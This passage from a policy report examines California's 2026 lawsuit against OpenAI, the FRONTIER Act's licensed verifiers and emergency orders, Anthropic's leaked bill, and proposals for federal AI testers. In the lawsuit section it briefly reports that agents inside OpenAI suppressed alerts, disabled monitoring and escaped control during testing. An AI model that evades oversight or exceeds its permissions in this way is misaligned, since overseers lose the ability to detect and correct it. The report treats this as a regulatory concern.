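On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law. Both are general laws much older than SB 53.

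Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He also pointed to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. His objection to being singled out is fair, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents, but it does not answer the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI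 told the public and what it knew at the time.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The allegation is unproven, and the figure depends heavily on what counts as losing control. Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30, whereas METR had no subpoena power and investigated the company by agreement.

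Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the alleged violations. He is also seeking $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, they would total $5 billion.

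Lawsuits are a poor replacement for testing because they usually begin after the harm has occurred. Still, this lawsuit could produce the fullest public account of how a leading company tests its agents, unless the parties settle first.

### The federal order and the June draft

President Trump signed an executive order on a national policy framework for AI in December 2025. It aims to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depends on the courts and on how much a state needs the funding. Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the RAISE Act that month, and Illinois enacted its law the following July. The order gives no new duties to the Center or outside evaluators.

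Congress could override the states. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would establish the Center in law, with a director, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, to oversee evaluations of American and competitors' systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). AI Brief (2026), citing FedScoop, puts the proposed funding at $100 million a year, ten times the Center's current budget. The draft also provides for independent private verifiers.

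In return, states would lose their power over AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper warned that this could override all three state laws on frontier developers. One safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The White House, by contrast, was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports.

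Writing the Center into law would make it harder for a later administration to abolish or ignore it. But it might not have prevented the halt to public reports that followed days later, because a director who owes the job to the Commerce Secretary is unlikely to publish against the administration's wishes unless the law requires publication.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan moved the draft's rules for frontier developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which is now the main bill on the subject before Congress. The House sent it to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September, although 11 had cleared committee over the summer.

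The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), does not mention the Center. It gives the main powers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and the duties of developers grow with their size:

1. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
2. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check that they follow it.
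3. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a verifier licensed by the government.

The verifier's job is harder than the Illinois auditor's because the verifier has to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. That principle is reasonable, but the balance is hard to measure because nobody has good data on the probability of a catastrophe.

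#### How independent the verifiers would be

A verifier could demand records, access to systems and interviews with employees, while the evaluators now working inside OpenAI can only request them. It would report at least every six months to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not press for changes before officials saw the findings. The company would then have 30 days to publish a redacted copy and explain the redactions.

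The public could not challenge those redactions. Only federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask the Under Secretary to review them, and the bill exempts the reports from the Freedom of Information Act.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* argues that the plan uses the expertise and competitive incentives of private specialists, while Commerce sets the licensing criteria. The argument is strong, given how much trouble the Center has had hiring. But the developer would choose its verifier, so verifiers could also compete by being lenient. The Under Secretary could revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, which should discourage leniency.

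The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. Small nonprofits might refuse the work without that protection, but it gives verifiers less reason to be careful, so the licensing office would need to be competent. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill on this point and notes that the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, developers may be able to build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

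#### What states would lose and keep

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as measures the bill would override. The override has no end date, whereas the June draft limited it to three years. It would take effect immediately, but developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and the government would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. As a result, companies might not have to report incidents to anyone for several months.

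The bill covers one kind of incident better than New York's law does, because it counts any loss of control, whether or not someone is hurt. OpenAI would have had a hard time arguing that the bill didn't cover the Hugging Face attack. But the bill would also stop states from requiring reports on incidents that companies don't have to report federally, including a "material failure of a safety mitigation." A failed safeguard might go unreported if it led to no loss of control or other serious incident.

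States could still enforce general laws, so a suit like Bonta's could probably go ahead. They could also pass laws to protect children from AI systems and set conditions for the systems that state governments buy. A state could therefore refuse to buy a model until someone had tested it for discrimination and published the results. None of the three states' frontier laws sets such a condition, but doing so may be the easiest way for a state to start public testing of everyday harms.

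#### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding. A company could get a hearing and see the evidence, but until the Secretary issued a final order, it could challenge the first order in court only on constitutional grounds.

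This would be the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it apparently did when it forced Anthropic's models offline in June. The new power would be broader than any in Biden's order, but companies would know the rules.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would not require evaluators to have a license, and the government could block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision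 was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

Dropping the license would let evaluators such as METR start without waiting for a new federal office, but it would also remove the main protection against a company hiring a friendly but incompetent evaluator. The court requirement is easier to defend, since Anthropic lost weeks of sales in June over evidence the government never published. But judges would need time to understand a dangerous model, and a company could keep using it in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act's short suspension followed by a hearing seems safer.

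### Proposals for the federal testers

The bills mostly rely on private organizations to check companies. Other proposals would change the federal testing system or create a new body for the industry. To replace what the AI Safety Institute published in 2024, a tester would need technical skill, independence from developers and freedom to publish its results.

| Proposal | Technical skill | Independence from developers | Public results |
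|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded research centers as assessors | Strong on cyber | Strong | Criteria for partners, but not test results |
| More money and support for the Center | Good, if it can hire | Public funding, but voluntary access | None guaranteed |
| An independent standards body | Could pay industry salaries | Depends on who pays for and runs it | Depends on its rules |

#### Federally funded research centers

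The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding outside assessors to the classified system under Executive Order 14409. The Defense Department would choose them from federally funded research and development centers, which work for government agencies under long-term contracts. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for government use.

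These centers have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. They are less independent of the government, because the Defense Department would pick them and they would be checking the judgments of the NSA, which is part of that department. They could still catch a technical mistake, but they would probably be reluctant to say publicly that the NSA had set its threshold badly.

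The tests would stay classified under the plan, so it would not restore public results. But NIST would publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models. A hospital could then see whether it qualified and what it would have to change. Publishing the criteria would cost little and reveal no test questions, and the government could do it even if it rejected the rest of the plan.

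#### More money for the Center

In early June 2026, OpenAI called for more funding and support for the Center. More money would help the Center build skill, since its budget is a small fraction of what IFP estimated its assigned work would cost. OpenAI also had a practical reason to support the Center, because the Center's testers had helped secure ChatGPT Agent.

A better-funded Center would still need permission from OpenAI and its competitors to test their unreleased models. More funding would not restore the reports either, because officials stopped them by instruction, not by cutting the budget. Congress could require the Center to publish an unclassified summary of every evaluation within a fixed time, with redactions for unfixed software flaws and weapons information. Of the three proposals, a better-funded Center that had to publish these summaries would come closest to restoring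 what the public had in 2024.

#### A standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an independent standards body modeled on the financial industry's. The main American example is FINRA, a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. Its members fund it through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them.

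A body like this could pay enough to hire from AI companies, but it would be harder to keep independent than FINRA. Thousands of firms fund FINRA, while only a handful of companies build frontier models, so each would have far more influence over its regulator. Federal oversight would help, and so would compulsory fees, because no company could then threaten to withdraw its money.

FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories but keeps the results of routine inspections of individual firms confidential. An AI body that copied this arrangement would tell the public about punishments but not about most tests. But FINRA exists largely to protect ordinary investors from misleading sales and bad advice. An AI body with a similar purpose would have a reason to test whether chatbots mislead their customers. Neither of the other proposals would require such tests.
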